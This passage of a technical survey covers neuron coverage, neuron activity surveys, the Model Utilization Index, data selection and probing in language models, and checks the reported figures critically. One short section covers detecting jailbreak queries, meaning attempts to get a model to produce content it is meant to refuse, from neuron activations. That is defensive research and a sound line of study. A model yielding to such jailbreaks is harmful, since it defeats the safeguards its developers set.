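| Mean change over all ten minimums | +1.55 points | −1.85 points |

The failure rate is the share of tests that the model gets wrong. Sekhon and colleagues report a 13% improvement in detecting failures, but this figure is for BERT and uses the best minimum for each kind of test, which they picked after seeing the results. In the tests that change names, the rate rose from 5% to 100%. To reach 100%, the set must have lost every passing test, so it lost at least 95% of the original tests. The mean rate over the ten minimums was 17%.

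The mean changes in failure rate are close to what random deletion would produce. Deleting tests at random does not change the expected failure rate, and filtering by coverage raised the mean rate for 13 of the 23 kinds of test on BERT and for only 7 on RoBERTa. If 150 of 1,500 tests fail and the filter removes 63% of the tests without changing the failure rate, 555 tests remain and about 55 of them fail. The smaller set still exposes failures and takes much less computation to run, but it omits some failing tests. This may not matter much if the omitted failures repeat the ones that remain.

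The mask, which limits the count to important words and word pairs, made little difference. Without it, coverage gave mean changes of +1.10 points for BERT and −1.10 for RoBERTa.

Sekhon and colleagues compared coverage with random selection for choosing altered sentences to add to BERT's training data. On a sentiment task, adding 6,541 sentences raised accuracy from 90.22% to 90.41% when they were selected by coverage and to 90.45% when they were selected at random. On duplicate-question detection, coverage did slightly better than random selection, with 91.03% against 90.96%.

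They also scored three rounds of Dynabench, a collection of inference questions that gets harder each round. Mask Neuron Coverage was 0.175 for the first round, 0.179 for the second and 0.181 for the third. The scores rise with difficulty, but three values so close together are weak evidence that coverage measures difficulty.

Even a filter that worked much better than random deletion would not reveal what any neuron does. The score counts the sections that the tests reach across all neurons, regardless of what each neuron contributes. A neuron can be active without affecting the answer, like neuron D in the four-neuron example, and the filter may keep a sentence just because it reaches a new section of such a neuron's range. The filter can work as long as similar sentences produce similar activations, even if they do so in neurons that the model does not use.

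### Errors compared with harmless changes

Ren and colleagues carried out the broadest of these experiments on language models. Their models range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once; GPT-2 and Llama 2 are decoder-only models, which generate text token by token; and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. The classification tasks are to identify the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a film review, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The generation tasks are translation and summarization. The researchers fine-tuned the models with five random seeds and averaged the results.

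The tests used seven criteria: NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, CC and NLC+, the version of NLC that ignores any input that would lower the score. NC had three thresholds, KMNC had three section counts, and the other five criteria had one setting each, which makes 11 settings. Applying these to BERT, Llama 2 and T5 gives 33 cases for the classification tasks.

The four research questions were whether coverage responds to errors, whether it is higher for more varied texts, whether it is higher for texts from more classes, and whether it helps a program generate inputs that cause errors.

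For the question about errors, Ren and colleagues began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They then made noisy copies, with small changes that leave the prediction the same, and erroneous copies, with small changes that make it wrong. In one pair of questions, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the prediction, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. Adding 5,000 copies of either kind doubles the test set, so any difference between the two increases in coverage cannot come from the number of texts.

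Adding noisy copies to the set raised NBC for Llama 2 almost as much as adding erroneous copies, which raised it from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%. Without the noisy copies for comparison, the criteria would have looked very responsive to errors. The table shows the average increase in percentage points from each kind of copy, with noise first and errors second.

| Criterion | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
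|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| CC | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32 percentage points in their main finding but 0.28 in the running text, and their rounded values for all 11 settings average 0.23. Whichever figure is right, a tester who sees coverage rise by 20 points cannot tell whether the new texts exposed errors or just contained harmless typos.

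The difference is small but probably not entirely due to chance. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, and errors added significantly more coverage than noise in 16 of the 26 testable comparisons (p below 0.05). The clearest case was NC at a threshold of 0.75 in decoder-only models, where errors added more than twice as much coverage as noise. Neither NLC nor NLC+ showed a significant difference for any type of model, and adding either kind of copy to the set lowered NLC.

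### Variety and balance

Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with an equally large set made up of a few of those texts and many slightly altered copies of them, and with a larger set of copies made from the same few texts. They expected the originals to score highest, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one, and report this order in 26 of the 33 cases. The printed scores support only 25 of these, because NLC+ for T5 was 47.9% for the originals and 48.1% for the larger set of copies.

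For Llama 2, NC at a threshold of 0.75 was 37.1% for the originals, 31.3% for the larger set of copies and 28.4% for the smaller one. The sets were in the expected order on NBC, SNAC and CC for all three models. Most of the failures involved NLC or NLC+, or thresholds so low that coverage was near its maximum. On the generation tasks, the order held in 18 of 22 cases. Including the 26 earlier cases where it held, the total is 44 of 55, although the paper gives the total as 56.

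The expected order follows the one Yuan and colleagues used to evaluate NLC, and Kim and colleagues question whether that order is a valid standard. One problem is that a larger set of copies tends to have higher coverage than a smaller one even if it is no more varied. The originals and the smaller set of copies contain the same number of texts, so comparing them avoids this problem. In that comparison, the originals scored higher in 30 of 33 cases and tied in the other three, which is better evidence than the 26.

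To test the effect of class balance, Ren and colleagues used 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For BERT, NC at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59.0% to 67.5% and then to 83.0%. The first increase again reflects the number of texts, but the second, which was larger in this example, occurred with that number unchanged. The test compares only one class with two equal ones, so it doesn't show whether coverage would fall noticeably if 60% or 90% of the texts came from one class.

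Texts with different wording and subjects tend to produce different activations, so a varied set should cover more of them. A coverage score could help someone choose which texts to label when they can label only a few. When the labels are already known, counting them is a simpler way to check the balance.

### Using coverage to search for errors

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide fuzzing, a testing method that repeatedly alters inputs to find changes that cause failures. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered ones by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage without causing an error, the guided program queued it for further changes. Without guidance, the program altered the original texts at random.

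| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 texts | Gain in percentage points | Reported time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | | |
| NC | 1,604 | 0.15 | 97 |
| NBC | 1,815 | 2.26 | 115 |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 2.12 | 157 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC | 2,045 | 4.56 | 265 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain from guidance as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The counts support the abstract's figure. Together, the three criteria produced 456 more errors per 10,000 texts than random changes did, which is an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. NC alone added almost no errors.

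For translation and summarization, Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a model's output matches a reference text. Random changes lowered it by 7.11%, and changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%. The guided run took about 2.1 hours.

It is hard to tell how much of these gains is due to coverage. The guided program can alter a text it has already altered, so some of its texts may contain more changes than the random ones, and more changes may cause more errors. A program that put randomly chosen texts back in the queue would be a fairer comparison. At its rate of 15.89%, random alteration would need about 2,870 more texts to match the 2,045 errors, and generating them might take less time than measuring coverage.

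These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Harel-Canada and colleagues, who found fewer errors as they put more weight on coverage. Their algorithm had to cause errors and even out activations in the same image. In fuzzing, coverage only affects which texts the program alters next, so seeking coverage does not interfere with causing errors in this way.

### Recognizing jailbreak queries

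A jailbreak query tries to get a language model to produce content its developers want it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on neuron activation features, and it separated normal queries from jailbreak queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%.

Like any probe, this classifier can be accurate without identifying the mechanism that leads a model to comply with a harmful request. Jailbreak queries differ from normal ones in several ways, including wording and subject. If their wording is unusual, for example, neurons that respond to unusual wording will help the classifier even if they don't influence whether the model complies.

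Zhou and colleagues suggest that normal and jailbreak queries activate different neurons in models with safety training because jailbreak queries bypass the neurons that reject harmful requests. But they also found differences in coverage in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, which have had no safety training. They suggest that these differences may come from the subject of the queries, unusual templates and instructions, or more varied outputs. The same factors could also explain the differences in models with safety training.

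Testing the classifier on harmless queries with the same unusual wording would help to separate these possibilities. If it labelled them as jailbreaks, it would be responding to the wording. If it did not, its neurons could still carry information about harmful content without affecting the model's answer. Ablating those neurons would test whether they affect the answer.

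## Surveys of which neurons are active across a corpus

A survey keeps a separate record for each neuron, whereas a coverage score combines the activity of all the neurons into one number for a set of inputs. The researcher runs a large and varied corpus through the model, lists the tokens on which each neuron is active, and uses that list to describe the neuron. The method is observational because the researcher doesn't change the model while it runs.

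The most basic entry in the record is a neuron's activation frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$f_n = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[a_n(x) > 0]$$

Here C is the corpus, x is one token in its context, and the term in the sum is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. A neuron with a frequency of zero on a large and varied corpus is a dead neuron. For other neurons, researchers can look for tokens, phrases or positions that account for most of the activity.

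### Dead neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports a survey of this kind on OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. The models use ReLU, so every hidden neuron's activation is either exactly zero or positive, and the researchers did not have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active.

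The search for dead neurons used over 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, maths problems, legal texts, medical abstracts and other sources. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most dead neurons were also those where the remaining neurons were active least often. Larger models had more dead neurons.

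Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent simple patterns, such as particular words. The number of these patterns is limited, so a large model can have neurons dedicated to some of them. Later layers represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to represent several concepts and is active more often.

A neuron that looks dead may be unable to activate, or it may respond to a pattern too rare to occur in the corpus. Voita and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A neuron active on one token in 10 million would have been active about 18,000 times during OPT's training on 180 billion tokens. If its activations were spread at random, a survey of 20 million tokens would still have a 14% chance of missing it. Repeating the survey with larger and larger corpora would help distinguish these cases, because the number of neurons that look dead should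 keep falling if many of them respond to rare patterns.

The number of dead neurons depends on more than model size. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had none, although both smaller and larger OPT models did. This model applies layer normalization, which rescales a token's vector, after the attention and MLP parts of each block, while the other OPT models apply it before them. Voita and colleagues think this explains why the model has no dead neurons, but it is the only OPT model that normalizes this way, so another difference could be responsible.

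### Detectors for tokens, phrases and positions

Voita and colleagues used a smaller corpus of over 5 million tokens to find out what the active neurons in the first half of each model respond to. They identified token detectors, neurons that are active on a few particular tokens whatever the context, in three steps:

1. They picked neurons for which five tokens or fewer account for at least 95% of the activations.
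2. For each of these neurons, they kept only the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. They checked that the tokens they had kept still account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

The second step excludes neurons whose activation depends on context. A neuron that is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers would pass the first step but fail the second.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". These are a small minority of the model's neurons. One of the paper's examples is neuron number 35,511 in its layer, so that layer alone has more than six times as many neurons as the model has token detectors.

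No layer of this model had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers had detectors for over 10,000, or about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary. Most of the tokens detected in each layer had no detector in earlier layers. Voita and colleagues conclude that the layers divide the vocabulary among themselves. The 95% limits may hide some overlap, however, because a neuron in a later layer that was active on 90% of the occurrences of "school" would not count as a detector for that word. Pairs and triples of tokens gave similar results, with an even larger gap between small and large models.

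Voita and colleagues also used the model's weights to estimate how each detector affects the next token. The neuron that detects "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers the score of "school" itself. More than 80% of the detectors in the largest model lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing the current token's identity while the model prepares to predict the next one. The calculation covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, which later layers may strengthen or cancel.

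Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues noticed these during the search for dead neurons, when they found neurons that were active only at the first few positions. To find more, they calculated the mutual information between activity and position:

$$I_n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_n^{(p)}\log\frac{f_n^{(p)}}{f_n} + \left(1-f_n^{(p)}\right)\log\frac{1-f_n^{(p)}}{1-f_n}\right]$$

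where T is the length of the text and f_n^(p) is the neuron's activation frequency at position p. The result is zero if position makes no difference. With natural logarithms, it is 0.02 for a neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in the first half of each text and 40% in the second. If the frequencies are 70% and 30%, it is 0.08, which is above the limit of 0.05 that Voita and colleagues used.

In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are each active in regularly spaced bands of positions. The bands are shifted so that together they cover all 2,048 positions. The largest models have no such neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on exact positions.

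### Models without exact zeros

The figure of 70% comes from a ReLU model and does not carry over to most newer models. Llama and Qwen models, for example, use a gated MLP with a function called SiLU:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU gives −0.27 for an input of −1 and −0.03 for an input of −5, where ReLU would give zero for both. The gated MLP then multiplies SiLU's output by a second number, so even −0.03 can become a sizeable activation. If "active" means "not zero", almost every neuron in such a model is active on every token, and a survey will find practically no dead neurons.

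A neuron could instead be called dead if its activation always stays close to zero, but this again requires choosing a threshold. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, between 3% and 63% of Llama 2's neurons would have been dead by this definition, depending on the threshold. A neuron with small activations can still matter if its row of W_out is large, and its activations can vary in a way that later layers use. A neuron that is always at 0.5 would count as active at a threshold of 0.25, even though it carries no information about the text.

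### The Model Utilization Index

Ranking the neurons avoids the need for a fixed activation threshold. Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, do this in their Model Utilization Index, which estimates how much of a model a benchmark uses:

1. The model answers a benchmark question. For each token y of the answer, every MLP neuron receives a score of a_n(w_n · u_y), where a_n is its activation, w_n is its row of W_out, and u_y is the vector that the model uses to calculate the score of token y. This estimates how much the neuron directly raised the score of that token.
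2. In each layer, the neurons with the top 0.1% of scores count as used. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is about 14 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer.
3. The used neurons from all the questions go into one set, which contains each neuron only once.
4. The index is the size of this set divided by the total number of MLP neurons:

$$\mathrm{MUI}(T) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{q \in T} K(q)\right|}{|N|}$$

where K(q) is the set of neurons used for question q.

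The index closely resembles top-k neuron coverage, with contribution scores in place of activations. It depends mainly on how much the top neurons change from one question to the next. If exactly 0.1% of the neurons count for each of 100 questions, the index is 0.1% when those neurons are always the same and 10% when they never overlap. Cao and colleagues describe the index as a measure of a model's effort, but the cut-off is always 0.1%, so the index can't rise just because a question makes more neurons contribute strongly.

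Like threshold coverage, the index can only rise as questions are added, so it allows comparisons only between models that answer the same questions.

Cao and colleagues calculated the index for general-purpose models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of maths, coding, science and general reasoning. More accurate models tended to have a lower index. The curve they fitted to the combined results is

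$$\mathrm{MUI} = 26.05 - 3.53 \ln P$$

where P is accuracy and both quantities are percentages. Doubling a model's accuracy therefore goes with a fall of about 2.4 points in the index. At 100% accuracy the curve gives 9.77%, which Cao and colleagues suggest may be a lower limit, though they warn that the figure may not be precise.

The fit excludes models specialized for one kind of task, which behave differently. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, had a higher index than Llama 2 on maths problems, where it was less accurate, but also on coding problems, where it was more accurate.

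The relationship between accuracy and the index also changes during training. Cao and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. Accuracy and the index mostly rose together until the model had seen 3 trillion tokens. The index fell consistently only between 3 and 4 trillion tokens, while accuracy continued to rise.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin et al., 2025) extended the index to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper multiplies a neuron's score by the weight the router gives to its expert. It divides by the number of neurons in all the experts, including those the router didn't choose.

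Among the 13 models tested, newer versions within a family tended to be more accurate and have a lower index. Some models have shared experts, which run on every token, and these supplied a large share of the top neurons. In DeepSeek-MoE, shared experts made up 84% of the experts that were consistently important across maths, coding and general knowledge. This may be partly because running on every token gives them more chances to reach the top 0.1%.

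### Whether lower use means greater ability

Cao and colleagues argue that if two models have the same accuracy, the one with the lower index has more general ability. They found that Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat had similar accuracy but Llama-2-7B-Chat had a lower index, which is consistent with their view that it is the stronger model.

For a broader check, they ranked nine models by ability and compared this ranking with two others, one by accuracy and one by accuracy divided by the square root of the index. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.86 for accuracy alone and 0.89 with the index included. Including the index raised the correlation on three benchmarks, did not change it on one, and lowered it on the two coding benchmarks.

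This is weak support, because Cao and colleagues ordered the models by hand, guided by their own plot of accuracy against the index. Their reference order therefore partly reflects the index, which gives an advantage to any ranking that includes it.

Several results from Ying and colleagues allow a better test. The table gives each model's accuracy and then its index, both in percent. GSM8K has school maths problems, MATH has competition problems, ARC has science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects.

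| Model | GSM8K | ARC | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.9 / 1.6 | 88.3 / 3.2 | 74.2 / 2.5 | 80.1 / 6.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.7 / 4.4 | 88.9 / 8.0 | 75.9 / 6.6 | 84.5 / 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 59.6 / 1.6 | 52.4 / 6.9 | 13.2 / 3.7 | 44.8 / 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90.0 / 7.2 | 93.3 / 12.0 | 90.7 / 11.5 | 81.6 / 26.1 |
| Qwen3-Next | 93.6 / 5.6 | 92.5 / 10.3 | 92.0 / 9.1 | 84.7 / 25.7 |

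The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released together, have similar accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and ARC. The smaller model's index is less than half the larger's, so by Cao and colleagues' argument it should be more capable. But the larger model scores 4.4 points higher on MMLU, the broadest test in the table. DeepSeek-MoE has a lower index than GPT-OSS-120B and is much less accurate on all four benchmarks, so a low index alone does not indicate ability.

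The change from Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-Next fits the claim better. The index fell on all four benchmarks and accuracy rose on three. But the two models also differ in architecture, which changes the number of neurons the index divides by.

The index also depends on how neurons are scored. Ying and colleagues attribute the low index of the GPT-OSS models to better generalization. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, without estimating the effect on the output token, the index of GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K rose from 1.6% to 4.7%, higher than that of two DeepSeek models (2.9% and 3.4%). It was also higher than theirs on the other three benchmarks in this comparison. With a third method, which uses the full gated activation and also estimates the effect on the output, GPT-OSS-20B again had the lowest index.

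Ability can also grow while the index rises. Ying and colleagues followed OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, from 0.5 to 5 trillion training tokens. Its accuracy on ARC rose from 25.7% to 60.5%, and its index rose from 10.8% to 15.2%. They call this the accumulating phase, and they use "evolving phase" for when accuracy rises and the index falls. Cao and colleagues had already named the other two combinations coarsening (lower accuracy, higher index) and collapsing (both lower). Because the scheme has a name for every combination, no result could count against it.

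Cao and colleagues found no significant difference in the index between questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and questions it got wrong. They see this as a sign that the index is reliable. One would also expect this result if the index measures how varied the questions are more than how well the model answers them.

A direct test of the claim would be to compare pairs of models with equal accuracy on one benchmark and see whether the one with the lower index does better on unrelated tasks. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to establish a quantitative link between the index and generalization.

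### Choosing training data

The index is easier to defend as a measure of how varied a set of questions is. Cao and colleagues found that, for a Llama 3.1 model, about 600 questions from a mix of maths, coding and general tasks gave as high an index as 1,200 questions of one kind. Several groups have since used neuron activity to choose examples for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

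Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, choose examples that activate neurons in the same pattern as a target task. They first run some examples of the task, such as maths problems, through the model and record how each layer's activations change between the first and last tokens. Principal component analysis then finds the direction v_l in which these changes vary most in layer l. The score of a candidate example is

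$$s = \sum_{l} A_l \cdot v_l$$

where A_l is the list of the layer's activations on that example. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores. Strong activations can raise the score as well as a close match in direction, so it depends both on which neurons are active and on how active they are.

Chen and colleagues used this method to pick 10% of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the selection. The average benchmark score was 37.20, compared with 36.03 for training on the full set and 35.69 for a random 10%. The gain over the full set is 1.17 points, which they report as 3.24%. A competing method that uses the model's uncertainty instead of its neurons scored 37.16.

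There is better evidence that the method can target a particular ability. Chen and colleagues made separate selections for general knowledge, maths, coding, multilingual questions and general reasoning. Each selection did better than the other four on its intended benchmark, though by only 0.03 points for general knowledge.

Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, asks whether it is better to choose examples that involve many units or examples that involve units strongly. The experiment does not count active hidden neurons. It uses an attribution method that passes scores backward through the network to estimate how relevant each dimension of the MLP output was to the prediction. If r_k is the relevance of unit k and P is the set of units with positive relevance, the two measures are

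$$\mathrm{ERS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k \in P} p_k \ln p_k\Big), \quad p_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_{j \in P} r_j}, \qquad \mathrm{PRM} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{k \in P} r_k$$

Effective relevance support (ERS) measures breadth, and positive relevance magnitude (PRM) measures average strength. If four units each have a relevance of 4, the ERS and PRM are both 4. If the relevances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the PRM is still 4, but the ERS falls to about 2 because one unit has most of the relevance.

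Le selected 30,000 examples from a pool of about 100,000, fine-tuned three small models on them, and ranked six selection methods on five benchmarks. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is the best possible. The middle column uses each method's best result from three training checkpoints, and the right-hand column uses the average of the three.

| Selection method | Best checkpoint | Average checkpoint |
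|---|---|---|
| Breadth (ERS) | 2.27 | 2.73 |
| Strength (PRM) | 2.73 | 3.07 |
| Random | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Gradient-based attribution | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 3.40 | 3.93 |
| Activation frequency | 3.60 | 3.73 |

Breadth ranked best in both columns, but it led random selection by only 0.14 places in the right-hand column. That column is the fairer comparison, because picking the best checkpoint after seeing the benchmark results favours methods whose scores vary a lot. On Qwen2-1.5B, strength ranked better than breadth, with an average rank of 2.40 compared with 2.80.

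Chen and colleagues' method did worse than random selection in Le's tests, although it did better in their own. Le used smaller models, a different pool of examples and a larger share of the pool. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit depends on the setting.

Selecting by breadth and selecting by strength produced very different sets of examples. On Qwen2-0.5B, the two sets had only 25% of examples in common, slightly less than the 30% expected from two random selections of this size. The sets selected by strength and by activation frequency had 72% in common. In one analysis, the share of examples about tables was three times as high in the breadth selection as in the pool, so some of the advantage of breadth may come from the mix of tasks. Le also found differences between the selections within each type of task.

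A variant of this approach measures the coverage of learned features instead of neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to pick out the features relevant to a task, then measures what share of those active somewhere in a large reference set are also active in the training data. This share had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training. Li and colleagues also generated new examples to activate the missing features. A model trained on 2,000 of these examples followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples from an earlier method. The two sets of examples differed in more than coverage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

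*Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage of features taken from a separate model that turns images and text into vectors, rather than coverage of neurons in the model being trained. Training on 10% of a dataset, chosen using these features and a quality score, gave 102% of the performance of training on all of it, compared with 95% for random selection. The method can therefore help choose data without revealing anything about the trained model's neurons.

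### Activity without effect, and dependence on the corpus

A neuron may be active without affecting the model's answer, like neuron D in the four-neuron example. Its contribution may be too small to matter, or another neuron may cancel it. The scores in the Model Utilization Index are more informative than activity alone because they estimate each neuron's direct contribution to the output. But if one neuron adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3, the first may still rank in the top 0.1% even though together they have no direct effect on it. A neuron that acts mainly through later layers may have a low score and still be important, and ablation could reveal this.

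The apparent meaning of a neuron can also change with the corpus. For example, a neuron might be active whenever the token "title" occurs and also on a certain phrase in contracts. In a corpus of news stories, "title" might account for 960 of its 1,000 activations (96%), so it would pass the test for a token detector. In a corpus of legal documents, "title" might account for only 500 of 1,000, and it would fail. The survey of OPT could contain this kind of error, because Voita and colleagues added the legal texts and medical abstracts only to count dead neurons. Some of the neurons they identified as token detectors may also respond to patterns that are common in legal or medical texts but rare in the smaller corpus.

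## Finding the fewest neurons that predict a property

In probing, the researcher starts with a property, such as a word's part of speech, and looks for the neurons whose activations predict it. This is the reverse of a corpus survey, which starts with a neuron and collects whatever activates it. Probing requires text already labelled for the property. The search may end with just one neuron or with a few hundred out of ten thousand.

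### The probing procedure

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed a way of ranking neurons with a probe. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, added a search for minimal neuron sets. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run labelled text through the model and record every neuron's activation on each word. BERT-base gives 9,984 numbers per word, counting all layers. If the tokenizer splits a word, its last piece represents it.
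2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from these numbers. It has one weight for each combination of neuron and label.
3. Rank the neurons by the size of their weights.
4. Train a new classifier on only the top-ranked neurons, and keep adding the next 1% of neurons while its accuracy is too low.
5. Stop when the accuracy comes within a chosen tolerance of the accuracy with all neurons. The neurons in use at that point are the minimal neuron set.

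The classifier in step 2 minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where z_i is the list of activations on word i, t_i is the word's correct label and θ is the set of weights. The first term falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct labels. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net.

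The two penalties treat similar neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier's weights for them must add up to 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron has all the weight or each has half, so L1 doesn't favor either split. The L2 penalty is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but 0.5 if they share it equally. L1 also pushes many weights to exactly zero, so with L1 alone, a neuron can end up with no weight just because a near-copy got the weight instead.

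Stronger penalties make the ranking clearer but the classifier worse. In the 2018 study, accuracy on English parts of speech was 94.0% without penalties and 93.4% with the chosen value of 0.00001 for both λ₁ and λ₂. Raising λ₁ to 0.001 lowered it to 82.8%. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice by scoring each pair of values with

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - (A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{penalized}})\right]$$

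The first difference is the classifier's accuracy on the top 20% of neurons minus its accuracy on the bottom 20%. The second is how much the penalties lower accuracy when the classifier uses all the neurons. The score is high if the ranking separates useful neurons from useless ones and the penalties lower accuracy only slightly.

Each label has its own weights, so the ranking has to combine them. For each label, the algorithm picks the neurons with the largest weights until those weights add up to a given percentage of the label's total. It merges the picks for all labels, raises the percentage and repeats. If a label's weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, its first neuron enters the ranking at 50% and its second at 80%. A neuron can therefore rank highly because of a single rare label.

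A probe's weights also depend on the scale of the activations. A neuron whose activations are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each neuron's activations by ten times their standard deviation. The paper uses a probe with an L1 penalty to predict whether a Qwen3 model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Because the models have far more neurons than the probe has training examples, the paper first uses a simpler statistical test to reduce the candidates to 131,072.

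### What a low rank means

The 2018 study examined a translation model and a language model, both recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer. Dalvi and colleagues checked their rankings by setting all but the selected neurons to zero in the classifier's input, and also by training a new classifier on the selected neurons alone. The table shows the accuracy on English parts of speech for the translation model, which was 93.5% with all neurons.

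| Neurons kept | Original classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The middle column shows how much the original classifier relied on the neurons, while the right-hand column shows how much information the neurons carry. A new classifier gets four out of five words right using the bottom 10% of neurons, which look useless in the middle column. A low rank therefore means that the original classifier did not need the neuron, but the neuron may still carry information about the property.

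Even 89.1% is below the 91.6% scored by giving each word its most frequent tag, without using the model. A probe could come close to that baseline just by recognizing words from their activations and memorizing a tag for each.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorize. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. For example, "house" might always count as a verb and "quickly" always as a noun. The labels have the same frequencies as in the real task but no linguistic pattern, so the probe can do well only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

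$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

With all of BERT's neurons, Durrani and colleagues' part-of-speech probe had an accuracy of 96.0% and a selectivity of 14.5 points, which means it got about 82% of the random labels right. With the top 400 neurons, its accuracy was almost the same, at 95.9%, but its selectivity rose to 31.7 points because it was much worse at memorizing the random labels.

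Durrani and colleagues see this as evidence that they selected the right neurons, but a probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights than one with 9,984, so its capacity to memorize would probably fall whichever neurons it used. Comparing its selectivity with that of a probe trained on 400 random neurons would show how much of the gain comes from the selection. The smaller probe still got about 64% of the random labels right, so much information about word identity remained in the selected neurons.

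### Clustering correlated neurons

Ranking requires labels for a particular task. In their 2020 study of redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues also used a separate step that needs no labels. They ran about 44,000 tokens through BERT and XLNet, another transformer of the same size, and calculated a distance between every two neurons x and y:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - |\rho(x, y)|$$

where ρ is the correlation between their activations. If one neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three words and another has 6, 4 and 2, their correlation is −1 and their distance is zero. A linear classifier can use either of them by changing the sign and size of the weight.

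The clustering algorithm starts with each neuron in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their neurons, until that distance passes a limit. The researchers then keep one random neuron from each cluster and train classifiers on those neurons.

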